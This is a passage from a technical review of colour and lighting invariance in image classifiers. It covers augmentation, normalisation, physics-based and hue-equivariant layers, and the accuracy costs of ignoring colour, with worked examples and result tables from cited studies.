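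Invariance seems to carry over to a new change when that change moves pixel values in roughly the same way as the changes used in training. A hue rotation preserves the values of each pixel's largest and smallest channels, whereas a saturation change alters the gap between them, which may be why training on hue changes did not help with saturation. Photographic negatives reverse light and dark, which may be why Le and Kayal's VGG still lost much of its accuracy on them after training on shifted colours.

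Training may not cover the strongest changes a classifier is tested on. Hue is the easiest case because the colour wheel is a closed circle and training could cover all of it, but Mertens and colleagues covered only part. Their random training angles went beyond 60 degrees for only about one picture in twenty and almost never beyond 90 degrees, while nearly half of their test shifts were larger than 90. Agreement on the test shifts above 30 degrees, calculated from their averages, still rose from 37% to 57% for AlexNet, from 62% to 76% for VGG-16 and from 62% to 75% for ResNet-18. The gains at angles rarely used in training were probably real, but these averages can't separate the shifts above 90 degrees from the smaller ones.

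Brightness has no such natural limit. Geng and colleagues trained networks with bias terms on darkened pictures, but the networks still failed in extreme darkness. The training had therefore let them handle darker pictures without removing the cause of the failure.

### What very large training sets change

Pretraining on hundreds of millions of web photographs has a similar effect to augmentation, because these include many badly lit, faded and filtered pictures. It also makes it harder to test models on unseen distortions. Geirhos and colleagues knew exactly which distortions their networks had been trained on, but nobody knows this for a model trained on a large part of the web. The LAION-C benchmark therefore uses invented distortions that are unlikely to appear in web photographs, and the best models now match or beat the best human participants on them. The narrow generalisation that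 Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 thus doesn't describe the strongest current models. However, the new distortions are mostly patterns and obstructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about colour and light.

Large models haven't made augmentation unnecessary. The 2026 study of robots that follow instructions still relied on it to make them robust to changes in lighting. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's result suggests that such retraining can take little computation, since five passes with very small weight updates were enough for their networks, which had between about 4 and 140 million weights. Whether a modern encoder would respond as well to such brief retraining is an open question.

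The kind of pretraining also affects whether a network's features keep colour. SimCLR's loss pushes a network to ignore colour, because it favours similar features for two altered views of the same image, and two views of a red car may be green and grey. Training a model to match photographs with captions instead encourages it to keep colour in its features, because some captions mention it, as in "a red car". Both models may still give the label "car" under any hue.

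## Building invariance into the network or its input

Training on altered images improves a classifier's predictions but doesn't guarantee them, whereas darkening an image is certain not to change the predictions of Geng and colleagues' networks without biases. A designer can get similar guarantees by correcting the image before it reaches the network, or by choosing layers whose arithmetic cancels the change.

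### Correcting the picture

Grey-world correction corrects for coloured light. It assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey, so any tint in the average comes from the light. It multiplies each channel by the gain that brings the channel's average to a fixed value. The table shows this correction for a three-pixel picture under white light and under the bluer light described earlier, which multiplies red by 0.8 and blue by 1.2.

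| Pixel | White light | Bluer light | Either one, corrected to an average of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | (200, 100, 50) | (160, 100, 60) | (200, 100, 60) |
| Green | (100, 200, 50) | (80, 200, 60) | (100, 200, 60) |
| Blue | (60, 60, 200) | (48, 60, 240) | (60, 60, 240) |

The two corrected pictures are identical, so the change of lamp doesn't affect the classifier's output. But the correction also made the white-light picture bluer, because this scene doesn't average to grey. A close-up of a lawn is even further from averaging to grey. If every pixel is (60, 120, 30), the corrected picture is a uniform grey.

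Per-image standardisation deals with brightness and contrast. The program subtracts the picture's own mean m from every value and divides by the picture's own standard deviation s:

z = (x − m)/s.

A brightness or contrast change turns each value x into a·x + b, with the same a and b everywhere. The mean becomes a·m + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s, so

(a·x + b − a·m − b)/(a·s) = (x − m)/s.

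Here is the same calculation on three grey pixels.

| Change | Pixel values | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 100, 150 | 100 | 40.8 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Add 40 | 90, 140, 190 | 140 | 40.8 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 60, 120, 180 | 120 | 49.0 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Halve the contrast | 75, 100, 125 | 100 | 20.4 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Add 120, then clip at 255 | 170, 220, 255 | 215 | 34.9 | −1.29, 0.14, 1.15 |

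In the first four rows the network receives exactly the same numbers, so its class scores and label are the same. In the last row clipping has brought the values of the two brighter pixels closer together, so the standardised values differ. Rounding causes a similar problem at very low contrast. With a contrast factor of 0.005, all three pixels round to 100, so the standard deviation is zero.

Whether standardisation cancels a brightness or contrast change also depends on the formula for the change. ImageNet-C brightens a picture by adding to each pixel's HSV value, which at the mildest level raises the three channels of the orange pixel (200, 100, 50) by 26, 13 and 6. Because the increase varies across channels and pixels, standardisation cancels it exactly only when the whole picture is grey. ImageNet-C's contrast change fades each channel towards its own average, and only standardising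 the three channels separately cancels it. Separate standardisation also cancels the effect of coloured light, but, like the grey-world method, it removes real green from a picture that is mostly lawn.

Photographs taken at night are a harder test than any of these formulas. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object, 1,000 of each, and tested it on other photographs taken by day and at night. The ordinary network got 80.4% right by day and 48.3% at night. Standardising each picture lowered these figures to about 63% and 42%. Four published colour corrections, applied before the network, scored between 61% and 71% by day and between 30% and 44% at night. The experiment doesn't explain why standardisation did so much harm by day. Its failure to help at night is less surprising,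 because a street lamp lights one part of a scene and leaves the rest dark, so no single a and b describes the change across the whole picture.

### A first layer based on physics

Lengyel and colleagues therefore built a first layer, CIConv, that compares neighbouring points and not whole pictures. It starts from a model of how surfaces reflect light:

E = e·[(1 − ρ)²·R + ρ].

E is the light that reaches the camera from a point, e is the light falling on that point, R is the share that the material reflects, and ρ is the share that bounces off the surface as from a mirror. On a matte surface ρ is zero, so E = e·R. If the lamp lights two neighbouring points equally, dividing the difference between their E values by the average cancels e. For example, values of 40 and 60 differ by 20 and average 50, so the ratio is 0.4. In a quarter of the light the values are 10 and 15, and the ratio is 5/12.5,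 or 0.4 again.

The most successful version of the layer, called W, applies this idea in four steps:

1. It combines red, green and blue into three numbers per pixel: intensity, a yellow–blue difference, and a difference between green and the other two channels.
2. It measures how steeply each number changes across and down the picture, after smoothing over a small neighbourhood.
3. It divides these six slopes by the local intensity, squares them and adds them up.
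4. It takes the logarithm and standardises the result over the picture.

The output is a single-channel edge map, which an ordinary network takes as input. Training sets the width of the smoothing. A narrow width keeps both fine detail and noise. The width learned from daytime pictures was also the best for night pictures.

Dividing by local intensity cancels a brightness multiplier exactly. It doesn't cancel an added offset, which raises the intensity and leaves the slopes alone.

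The related layers E, C, N and H are based on different assumptions. E omits the division. C is also invariant to shading and shadow edges, N is invariant to those and to the colour of the light, and H is invariant to shading and mirror-like highlights but not to the light's colour.

| First layer | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| E | 79.8% | 50.0% |
| W | 81.5% | 59.7% |
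| C | 78.0% | 53.4% |
| N | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| H | 75.2% | 50.5% |

C, N and H, the layers invariant to the most changes, did worse than W. They lose edges between colours of low saturation and amplify noise in dark areas. E's slopes remove any uniform offset, and step 4 removes almost any uniform scaling, so E should be nearly as good as W against the brightness and contrast formulas. But it gained less than 2 points at night. The night photographs must therefore differ from daytime ones mainly in ways that vary across the scene, and W's advantage comes from dividing by the intensity of each neighbourhood.

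All the networks in the table were trained with random changes to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Without this augmentation, the ordinary network's score on night images fell from 48.3% to 36.0%, and W's fell from 59.7% to 53.6%. W without augmentation still beat the ordinary network with it, and W with augmentation did best.

The layer also helped with other tasks. In a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained only on daytime pictures, it raised the overlap with the correct labels from 34.1% to 41.6% on one set of night photographs and from 30.6% to 34.5% on another. Methods that also trained on night pictures reached 49.4% and 42.5%, so the physics-based layer provided only part of the improvement that night pictures can give. Both night sets are small (50 and 151 pictures). In a search for photographs of the same place by day and night, the layer raised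 the average precision of a ResNet-101 from 85.0% to 88.3%.

W's invariance still depends on a single, even light source and matte, opaque surfaces, which most scenes don't have. Lengyel and colleagues also point out that camera processing breaks the reflection model, so the layer may work better on data closer to the raw sensor output.

### Normalising inside the network

Instance normalisation placed directly after the first layer's filters cancels brightness and contrast changes, just as standardising the picture does. Such a change multiplies every value in a filter's channel by the same factor and adds the same offset. Instance normalisation removes both by subtracting the channel's mean over the single picture and dividing by its standard deviation. The exception is the border, where the software pads the picture with zeros that don't change with brightness or contrast.

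Using instance normalisation throughout a network has given mixed results. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 built this way averaged 83.2% accuracy over all corruptions on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, against 74.0% with ordinary batch normalisation. On ImageNet-C, however, it averaged 34.4%, against 40.2%. The average strength of a feature over a picture probably helps to tell some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, and instance normalisation removes it at every layer. These averages include noise and blur as well as lighting changes, so they don't show how the method performed on brightness and contrast alone.

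Test-time adaptation can cancel the same changes by replacing batch normalisation's stored means and variances with ones measured on the test pictures. If a and b are the same for every picture in the batch, the algebra above applies to the whole batch, and the first normalisation layer cancels the change. The cancellation is only approximate for a contrast change that fades each picture towards its own average, because b then differs between pictures.

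To limit the error from measuring only a few pictures, Schneider and colleagues blend the stored and measured figures:

new mean = (N × stored mean + n × measured mean)/(N + n),

where n is the number of test pictures and N sets how much weight the stored figure keeps. The same formula applies to the variance. With a stored mean of 4, a measured mean of 2, n = 8 and N = 32, the layer uses 3.6. The table gives ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better and the unadapted network scores 76.7.

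| Test pictures measured together | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Adapting to a single picture makes the network far worse than no adaptation if the stored statistics get little weight. With more weight on them (N = 16), even one picture helps. Most of the gain comes with the first 32 to 64 pictures.

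When its normalisation statistics came from the full test set, ResNet-50's error fell on all 15 corruptions, including brightness and contrast. The small ResNet-20 that Benz and colleagues adapted on CIFAR-10 did not improve on brightness or contrast, perhaps because its statistics came from only 32 images. Consistent with the algebra, updating only the first third of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's normalisation layers raised its average accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, slightly more than updating all of them (83.1%). Updating only the last third raised it to just 74.5%.

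Adaptation also needs the pictures in a batch to share one kind of change. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error was 61.1% without adaptation and 60.9% with it. The batch also needs a mixture of classes, or the measured averages will partly reflect the objects in the pictures. A camera over a car park would supply batches of cars, and the network would subtract some of what makes them look like cars. Since the answer for one picture depends on the others in its batch, the same photograph can get different labels in different batches.

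On the day and night photographs, a version of the network that computed its normalization statistics from each test batch scored 79.7% by day and 55.6% at night. It achieved about two-thirds of W's gain at night without a new layer, but it needed batches of night photographs.

### Filters that turn with the hue

None of these methods is designed for hue shifts. The colour-equivariant network that Lengyel and colleagues published in 2023 is. Each first-layer filter has a weight for red, green and blue at every position, and those three weights are a point in the same RGB space as a colour. The network learns one filter and makes two more by rotating its weights about the grey diagonal by 120 and 240 degrees. A rotation H preserves sums of products, so

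(H·pixel)·filter = pixel·(H⁻¹·filter).

Rotating an image's hue has the same effect on a filter's output as rotating the filter by the same angle in the opposite direction, and the set of filters already includes that rotated copy.

A filter that covers one pixel and has weights (2, −1, −1) responds to red. Its copies are (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

| Hue turn | Orange pixel becomes | Responses of the three copies | Largest |
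|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (200, 100, 50) | 250, −50, −200 | 250 |
| 60° | (133, 183, 33) | 50, 200, −250 | 200 |
| 120° | (50, 200, 100) | −200, 250, −50 | 250 |

Rotating the hue by 120 degrees only reorders the three responses, so a pooling step near the end of the network that takes the largest of each three makes the network invariant to that rotation. Lengyel and colleagues found that without this step, the network was no more accurate under hue shifts than an ordinary one.

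After a turn of 60 degrees the responses are new values, because no copy of the filter is turned by that angle. The largest response falls to 200. It would be lowest, at 132, after a turn of about 41 degrees, where the pixel's colour lies halfway between two copies. More copies would fill the gaps, but only rotations by multiples of 120 degrees keep every colour inside the RGB cube. In tests with two to ten copies, accuracy peaked at each angle that matched a copy, but the peaks were equally high only when the test pictures kept their out-of-range values.

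Ordinary preprocessing breaks the design because it subtracts a different mean from each channel, which moves the grey diagonal. The network must instead use one mean and one standard deviation for all three channels.

The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18s in which the first two of the four stages are equivariant. Flowers-102 contains images of 102 flower species, whose colour often helps identify them.

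| Network | Flowers, unaltered | Flowers, average over hue shifts | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, average over hue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Equivariant | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Equivariant, with colour jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

On flowers, the equivariant network trained without jitter was accurate at hue shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees and inaccurate in between, so its average accuracy across shifts was half its accuracy on unaltered images. A small amount of hue jitter widened the three peaks, and beyond a moderate strength the curve was flat. An ordinary network needs jitter over the whole hue wheel to achieve this, but the equivariant one needs only enough to cover the distance between copies.

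If the only goal is stability under hue shifts, adding jitter to an ordinary network therefore works better than using equivariant layers alone. Adding the layers to a network trained with jitter gains 3 points on flowers and less than 2 on ImageNet. The layers are also slower. With equal numbers of weights, a ResNet-18 needs 3.6 billion multiplications per picture, compared with 7.4 billion for one with two equivariant stages and 10.3 billion for a fully equivariant one.

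### Shifting the picture instead of the filter

*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) avoids the out-of-range colours by shifting the hue of the input image. The network's first step makes several copies of the image, with the hue shifted by equal steps in HSL, a colour space like HSV but with lightness in place of value. A hue shift in HSL always gives a displayable colour, so the design is exact at every step for any number of copies. With four copies, the steps are 90 degrees.

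The gain is clearest on rendered pictures of simple shapes in unfamiliar colours. When the hue of each part changed separately, an ordinary network misclassified 26.7% of the pictures, the rotated-filter design with four copies misclassified 0.5%, and the design with four shifted inputs misclassified none. The ordinary network's result varied widely between runs, and the difference between the two equivariant designs is tiny by comparison.

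Saturation is harder to handle than hue because it is bounded at 0 and 1. The 2024 network clips shifted values above 1, so the shift can't be reversed. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting mismatch at 0.445 on average, where 0 is exact.

They fix this by mapping the saturation range onto a circle. Each saturation becomes an angle, with full colour at the top, grey at the bottom and 0.5 halfway up. Starting from 0.5, successive quarter-turns give 1, 0.5, 0 and then 0.5 again. No saturation value is clipped, every step has an inverse, and the measured mismatch drops to about 0.000005. They treat lightness the same way.

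"Perfect" here refers to steps round the circle, not to the changes a photo editor makes. Halving the saturation moves a pixel with saturation 1 down by 90 degrees but a pixel with saturation 0.5 by only 30, so no single step matches the edit. The guarantee is therefore approximate for ordinary changes, and testing is the only way to find out how much it helps. The table gives error rates on photographs after a reduction of 0.5 in saturation or in lightness, for a plain ResNet, one trained with AugMix, and the circular network built for the quantity being changed.

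| Change and dataset | Plain | AugMix | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, Caltech-101 (objects) | 56.3% | 35.5% | 42.2% |
| Saturation, CIFAR-100 | 47.6% | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| Saturation, Stanford Cars | 37.3% | 30.2% | 42.9% |
| Lightness, Caltech-101 | 73.9% | 57.3% | 50.4% |
| Lightness, CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 52.6% |
| Lightness, Stanford Cars | 83.7% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

The circular network beat AugMix in three of six comparisons and lost in the other three. Other versions, which combine hue, saturation and lightness, did better on some datasets and worse on others. Yang and colleagues keep the number of weights fixed, so each extra copy of a filter leaves fewer distinct filters.

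The design worked better on changes that arise in real images. After training on photographs of toys in medium light, a ResNet-18 misclassified 37.7% of those taken in low light, while the best circular version misclassified 11.1%. In bright light, the error rates were 33.9% for the ResNet-18 and 24.3% for the circular version. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training pictures, a saturation version cut the error from 28.9% to 12.1%, while a hue version cut it only to 27.5%. The slides differ between hospitals mainly in saturation, so the benefit depended on matching the design to the change.

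### What ordinary networks already do with hue

Some of this structure appears in networks that were not specially designed for it. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) rotated the hue of images through the full colour wheel and tracked the features inside pretrained networks. The features traced a closed loop, which Sun split into waves that complete one, two or more cycles per turn of the wheel. The first two waves accounted for 84% to 88% of the movement and lay in nearly the same directions for objects of different shapes. An operation built from this pattern predicted the features of a recoloured image to within 0.4%.

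An untrained network had more of the pattern (97.6%, against 86.8% after training), so training isn't its main source. The pattern also weakens in deeper layers. The arithmetic of the first layer suggests why. Each filter computes a weighted sum of red, green and blue, and this sum follows one smooth wave per full turn as a colour rotates about the grey diagonal. Three filter copies are enough to determine that wave at every angle, so a 60-degree turn loses no information in the first layer's raw responses. The output differs because of the later steps, ReLU and taking the maximum.

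Sun found that ordinary networks are roughly equivariant to hue, meaning that their features change in an orderly way when the hue shifts. Those changes can still move the features across the border between two classes, so the predicted label can change.

### Which method handles which change

In the comparison below, "exact" assumes that nothing clips or rounds, and the equivariant designs need a pooling step before their output becomes invariant.

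| Method | Brightness | Contrast | Saturation | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-world correction | exact for a multiplier | no | no | no |
| Standardising each picture | exact | exact | no | no |
| CIConv, version W | exact for a multiplier | approximate | not tested | approximate |
| Instance normalisation after the first filters | exact, except at borders | exact, except at borders | no | no |
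| Batch figures from test pictures | approximate | approximate | not tested | not tested |
| Three rotated filters | no | no | no | exact at 120° and 240° |
| Four hue-shifted inputs | no | no | no | exact every 90° |
| Circular saturation and lightness, with four hue steps | approximate | no | approximate | exact every 90° |

The hue entry for W comes from 2023 tests by Lengyel and colleagues, in which a ResNet-18 with that layer had an accuracy of 65.8% on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 64.6% on average over hue shifts. Its accuracy changed less under hue shifts than that of the equivariant network without jitter, but was 4 points lower on unaltered pictures.

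Some of these methods combine without interfering. Rotating a picture's colours about the grey diagonal does not change the mean and standard deviation of its values, provided they are computed over all three channels together. Standardising the picture this way and then applying rotated filters would therefore make one network exactly invariant to brightness, contrast and hue turns of 120 degrees. Standardising each channel separately would break the hue invariance. The combined network would still not be invariant to saturation, but saturation changes harmed the tested classifiers least.

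## What invariance costs

Ignoring a change can harm a classifier in four ways. The classifier loses information that some labels depend on. It may also classify fewer unaltered pictures correctly, lose most of its accuracy on a few classes, or become more sensitive to some other change.

### Classes that differ only in hue

Suppose that every lemon in a test has a hue of 55 degrees, every lime has a hue of 95 degrees, and the pictures are otherwise identical. A classifier that puts the border at 75 degrees labels every picture correctly. A classifier that is invariant to every hue shift has to give a lemon the same label as a copy of that lemon shifted by 40 degrees, which is identical to a lime. It therefore gives every picture the same label, and with equal numbers of each fruit, half the labels are wrong.

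Invariance to small hue shifts does not reduce accuracy here. With shifts of up to 15 degrees, the lemons' hues run from 40 to 70 and the limes' from 80 to 110, so a border at 75 still separates them. The ranges meet when shifts reach 20 degrees, half the distance between the two classes. With larger shifts, some shifted lemons look exactly like some shifted limes, and no classifier can get both right.

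Training on random shifts can go further before it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. With shifts drawn evenly from up to 30 degrees in either direction, the lemon copies cover hues from 25 to 85 and the lime copies cover 65 to 125. A third of each fruit's copies fall between 65 and 85, where the network can only guess, but an unaltered lemon at 55 is still outside the range of the lime copies. With shifts of up to 50 degrees, the lime copies reach down to 45, and the network sees as many pictures at 55 degrees labelled "lime" as "lemon". Accuracy on unaltered pictures can therefore stay high even when the jitter is strong enough to make the classes overlap.

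Most real classes differ in more than hue, so ignoring it costs only what colour adds to the other clues.

### What colour jitter removes

A network that learns without labels is especially likely to lose colour information it will need, because its training ends before anyone decides which classes it will have to separate. Colour jitter stops such a network from matching two views of a picture by their colours, but it also leaves less colour information in the features for later tasks that need it. *Planckian Jitter* compares ordinary jitter with realistic changes of light, which imitate sources between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin. The first tests used a ResNet-18 trained without labels on the 32 by 32 pixel pictures of CIFAR-100. A simple classifier then learned from its frozen features, once for CIFAR-100, where colour plays only a minor role, and once for 102 flower species, with the pictures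 shrunk to the same size.

| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Ordinary jitter, with some views turned grey | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Ordinary jitter, no grey views | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Colour of the light only | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| Colour of the light, brightness and contrast | 47.3% | 42.8% |

Ordinary jitter scored nearly 13 points higher than the realistic changes on CIFAR-100 and nearly 13 points lower on flowers. Most of jitter's effect came from the grey views. Without them, its scores on both datasets were within a point of those of a network trained without colour changes. Realism did little for flowers, where adding changes in the colour of the light to changes in brightness and contrast raised the score by less than a point.

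The pattern was less clear on full-size images. The next table gives results for networks trained on ImageNet without labels. In the last two columns, the classifier received the joined features of two networks.

| Dataset | Ordinary jitter | Realistic light | Two jitter networks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 54.5% | 56.3% | 56.2% | 60.7% |
| Vegetables and fruit | 67.6% | 65.8% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
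| Textures | 71.4% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| Social events | 59.9% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Flowers | 93.2% | 90.3% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

Realistic light helped on birds and textures, but ordinary jitter did better on flowers and on vegetables and fruit, where one would expect colour to matter most. *Planckian Jitter* attributes this to full-size photographs showing enough shape and texture to identify a flower with little help from colour. This is plausible, since a ResNet-18 that Lengyel and colleagues trained with labels also gained 2 points on unaltered flowers from hue jitter. Losing colour thus does the most harm where the pictures give few other clues, such as at 32 pixels.

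Joining one network of each kind gave the best result on every dataset. It beat two jitter networks by 1 to 7 points, so the gain didn't come only from having more features. This approach requires training and running two networks.

Ordinary jitter also protected less against real changes in lighting than its wide range suggests. When the bird and vegetable pictures were lit by simulated lamps, the network trained on realistic light had almost constant accuracy between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, while the jitter network became less accurate as the light moved away from white.

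Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, kept colour information within a single network. They started from MoCo, a method similar to SimCLR, and gave the network several small output branches. One branch is trained to ignore every change. The colour branch is trained to match two views only if both received the same colour change, and to treat a view with different colours as if it came from another picture. A rotation branch does the same for rotation. The shared layers must therefore hold information about colour and rotation as well as what stays constant.

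They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the frozen features on other datasets.

| Features | 1,010 species (iNaturalist) | 200 bird species | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo with colour jitter | 36.2% | 36.7% | 81.0% |
| Shared layers, with colour and rotation branches | 44.0% | 39.6% | 79.2% |
| Features of all branches joined | 46.1% | 39.3% | 81.2% |

The joined features gained 10 points on the species without losing anything on the everyday classes. The comparison adds random rotation as well as the colour branch, so colour doesn't account for all of the gain.

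Xiao and colleagues also measured lost information directly, though only for rotation. They used a simple classifier to predict which of four orientations a picture was in. It was right 61.1% of the time with ordinary MoCo features, 43.3% with MoCo features trained to ignore rotation, and 65.2% when the model had a separate rotation branch.

### A robot that couldn't tell red from blue

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* gives the most practical example of lost colour. A robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, following an instruction in words. SmolVLA, a small model that turns camera pictures and instructions into movements, controlled the arm. The table gives its success over 80 trials in each condition.

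| Properties varied in training | Normal light | Disruptive light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| All of these except hue | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Varying everything helped under disruptive light but lowered the success rate by 30 points in normal light. In normal light, the robot grasped the wrong ball in about 46% of trials, which accounted for 90% of its failures, so it was nearly choosing at random. The hue variation covered the whole colour wheel, so the training pictures included red balls turned blue while the instruction still contained the word "red".

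Keeping hue fixed removed the loss in performance and most of the sensitivity to light. A harder test used red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which the training still varied. In normal light, the hue-preserving version succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials, compared with 65.0% for the version trained without any variation and 50.0% for the one that varied everything. Under disruptive light it succeeded in 72.5%, and every failure was a grasp of the wrong colour, so it still lacked some colour information, though less than the version that varied everything.

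The evidence for the remedy comes mostly from this one model. A second, larger model, π0.5, succeeded in only 47.5% of trials in normal light when trained without augmentation, and in 51.3% when trained with hue-preserving augmentation. However it was trained, most of its failures came from picking the wrong colour, so it had little colour skill for augmentation to destroy.

On an ordinary benchmark of simulated object-handling tasks, the model trained with every property varied succeeded in 89.8% of attempts with colour images and 90.5% with grey ones. The model trained without variation fell from 89.4% with colour images to 10.0% with grey ones. Full variation appeared to help without any drawback because few of the tasks required the robot to tell two objects apart by colour alone.

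### Fewer right answers on ordinary pictures

Colour often helps a network classify a picture even where no class depends on colour alone, so a network that uses it less may get fewer ordinary pictures right. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, measured this trade-off with an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness at each pixel and so responds mainly to moving edges. They used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the predicted probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher had learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. The student, a ResNet-34, learned from the ordinary photographs, their labels and the teacher's predictions.

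| Pictures | Ordinary ResNet-34 | Student of the event-camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| Greyscale | 62.4% | 64.6% |
| Average over ten hue shifts | 61.8% | 65.4% |

The student lost 4.2 points on normal pictures and gained 2.2 on grey ones. If p is the share of grey pictures among the inputs, the exchange pays when

2.2·p > 4.2·(1 − p), or p > 4.2/(4.2 + 2.2) = 0.66.

About two-thirds of the inputs would have to be grey for the method to be worth using. An archive of old press photographs might meet that threshold, but few other collections would. For hue shifts, the same calculation gives 54%. In general, a method that loses c points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains g on altered ones is worth using when the share of altered pictures exceeds c/(c + g), provided that all mistakes are equally serious.

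For greyscale, a program can avoid this trade-off by checking whether a picture's three channels are equal, then sending grey pictures to the student and all others to the ordinary network. This gives 73.9% accuracy on colour pictures and 64.6% on grey ones, but requires storing two networks. It doesn't work for changes that software can't detect reliably, such as a moderate hue shift.

The trade-off got worse with better training. When Kihara and colleagues retrained both networks for 300 passes with heavier augmentation, the ordinary one reached 75.9% on normal pictures and the student 70.8%, while the student's lead on hue shifts halved to 1.8 points. Hue-shifted pictures would now have to make up 74% of the total, up from 54%, for the student to match the ordinary network. The gain on colour doesn't require an event camera. A student whose teacher had learned from edge maps of the same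 photographs lost only 2.8 points on normal pictures and gained 4.3 on hue shifts.

Lower accuracy on ImageNet doesn't always mean worse features. With a simple classifier on top, the event-camera student averaged 1.6 points higher than the ordinary network across 19 other datasets. But when Kihara and colleagues ranked those datasets by gain, food photographs came last and bird species fourth from last, which fits the idea that the student had lost some useful colour information.

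### Losses hidden by the average

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls sharply. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops of increasing strength, 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over when they reused the networks' features to classify the 10,000 species in iNaturalist, where cropping in the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

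These results are about cropping. For colour, Balestriero and colleagues tested six already trained networks on jittered pictures. Accuracy held up under strong jitter for some classes but soon fell for others, and the pattern was largely the same across the networks. The researchers take this as a measure of whether jitter preserves the label, and argue that training on jittered pictures gives some classes more usable examples than others. But a network can fail on a jittered picture that a person would still name correctly, so the test can't separate changed labels from the network's ordinary sensitivity to jitter. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), which extends the question to training on blends of pictures, cites this work as evidence that colour jitter can favour some classes over others. The test can't establish that for training, because the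 networks were already trained when they were given the jittered pictures.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the reported harm came from ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, and many of its photographs show objects from two classes but carry one label. When they rescored the networks with newer labels that list every plausible answer for each picture, the 50 classes that cropping had harmed most lost 1 point of accuracy instead of 5, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy.

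Some of the harm was real, and colour jitter might cause harm in the same way. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labelled "car" in training. The network then learns to answer "car" for pictures of wheels, and accuracy on the wheel class drops. Switching off cropping for the harmed classes, as Balestriero and colleagues had tried, does not fix this because the misleading crops come from the car class. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened cropping for the 50 classes with the largest increase in false positives.

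| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Strong, but none for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Strong, but weaker for classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Their remedy recovered nearly half of the loss but lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. For lemons and limes, it would mean weakening the hue jitter on lemons, because training on lemons turned green leads the network to classify limes as lemons.

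They also trained a ResNet-50 with colour jitter at a strength of 0.1 on half the pictures. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 points and most classes gained, but a significant number lost accuracy, often because the network confused them with a class of a different colour or texture. Stronger jitter lowered the average. A strength of 0.1 is mild for brightness, contrast and saturation, which change by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. If the software followed torchvision's convention, though, it allowed hue shifts of up to 36 degrees, almost the whole difference in hue between the lemons and the limes.

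*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reported a training method, tested on five datasets, that limits how much augmentation widens the spread of accuracy across classes.

### Sensitivity that moves elsewhere

Training a network to handle one kind of image change can make it less accurate on another. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) examines two common training methods. One adds random noise to every pixel, and the other, adversarial training, uses tiny pixel changes chosen to harm the network's accuracy most. Both made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

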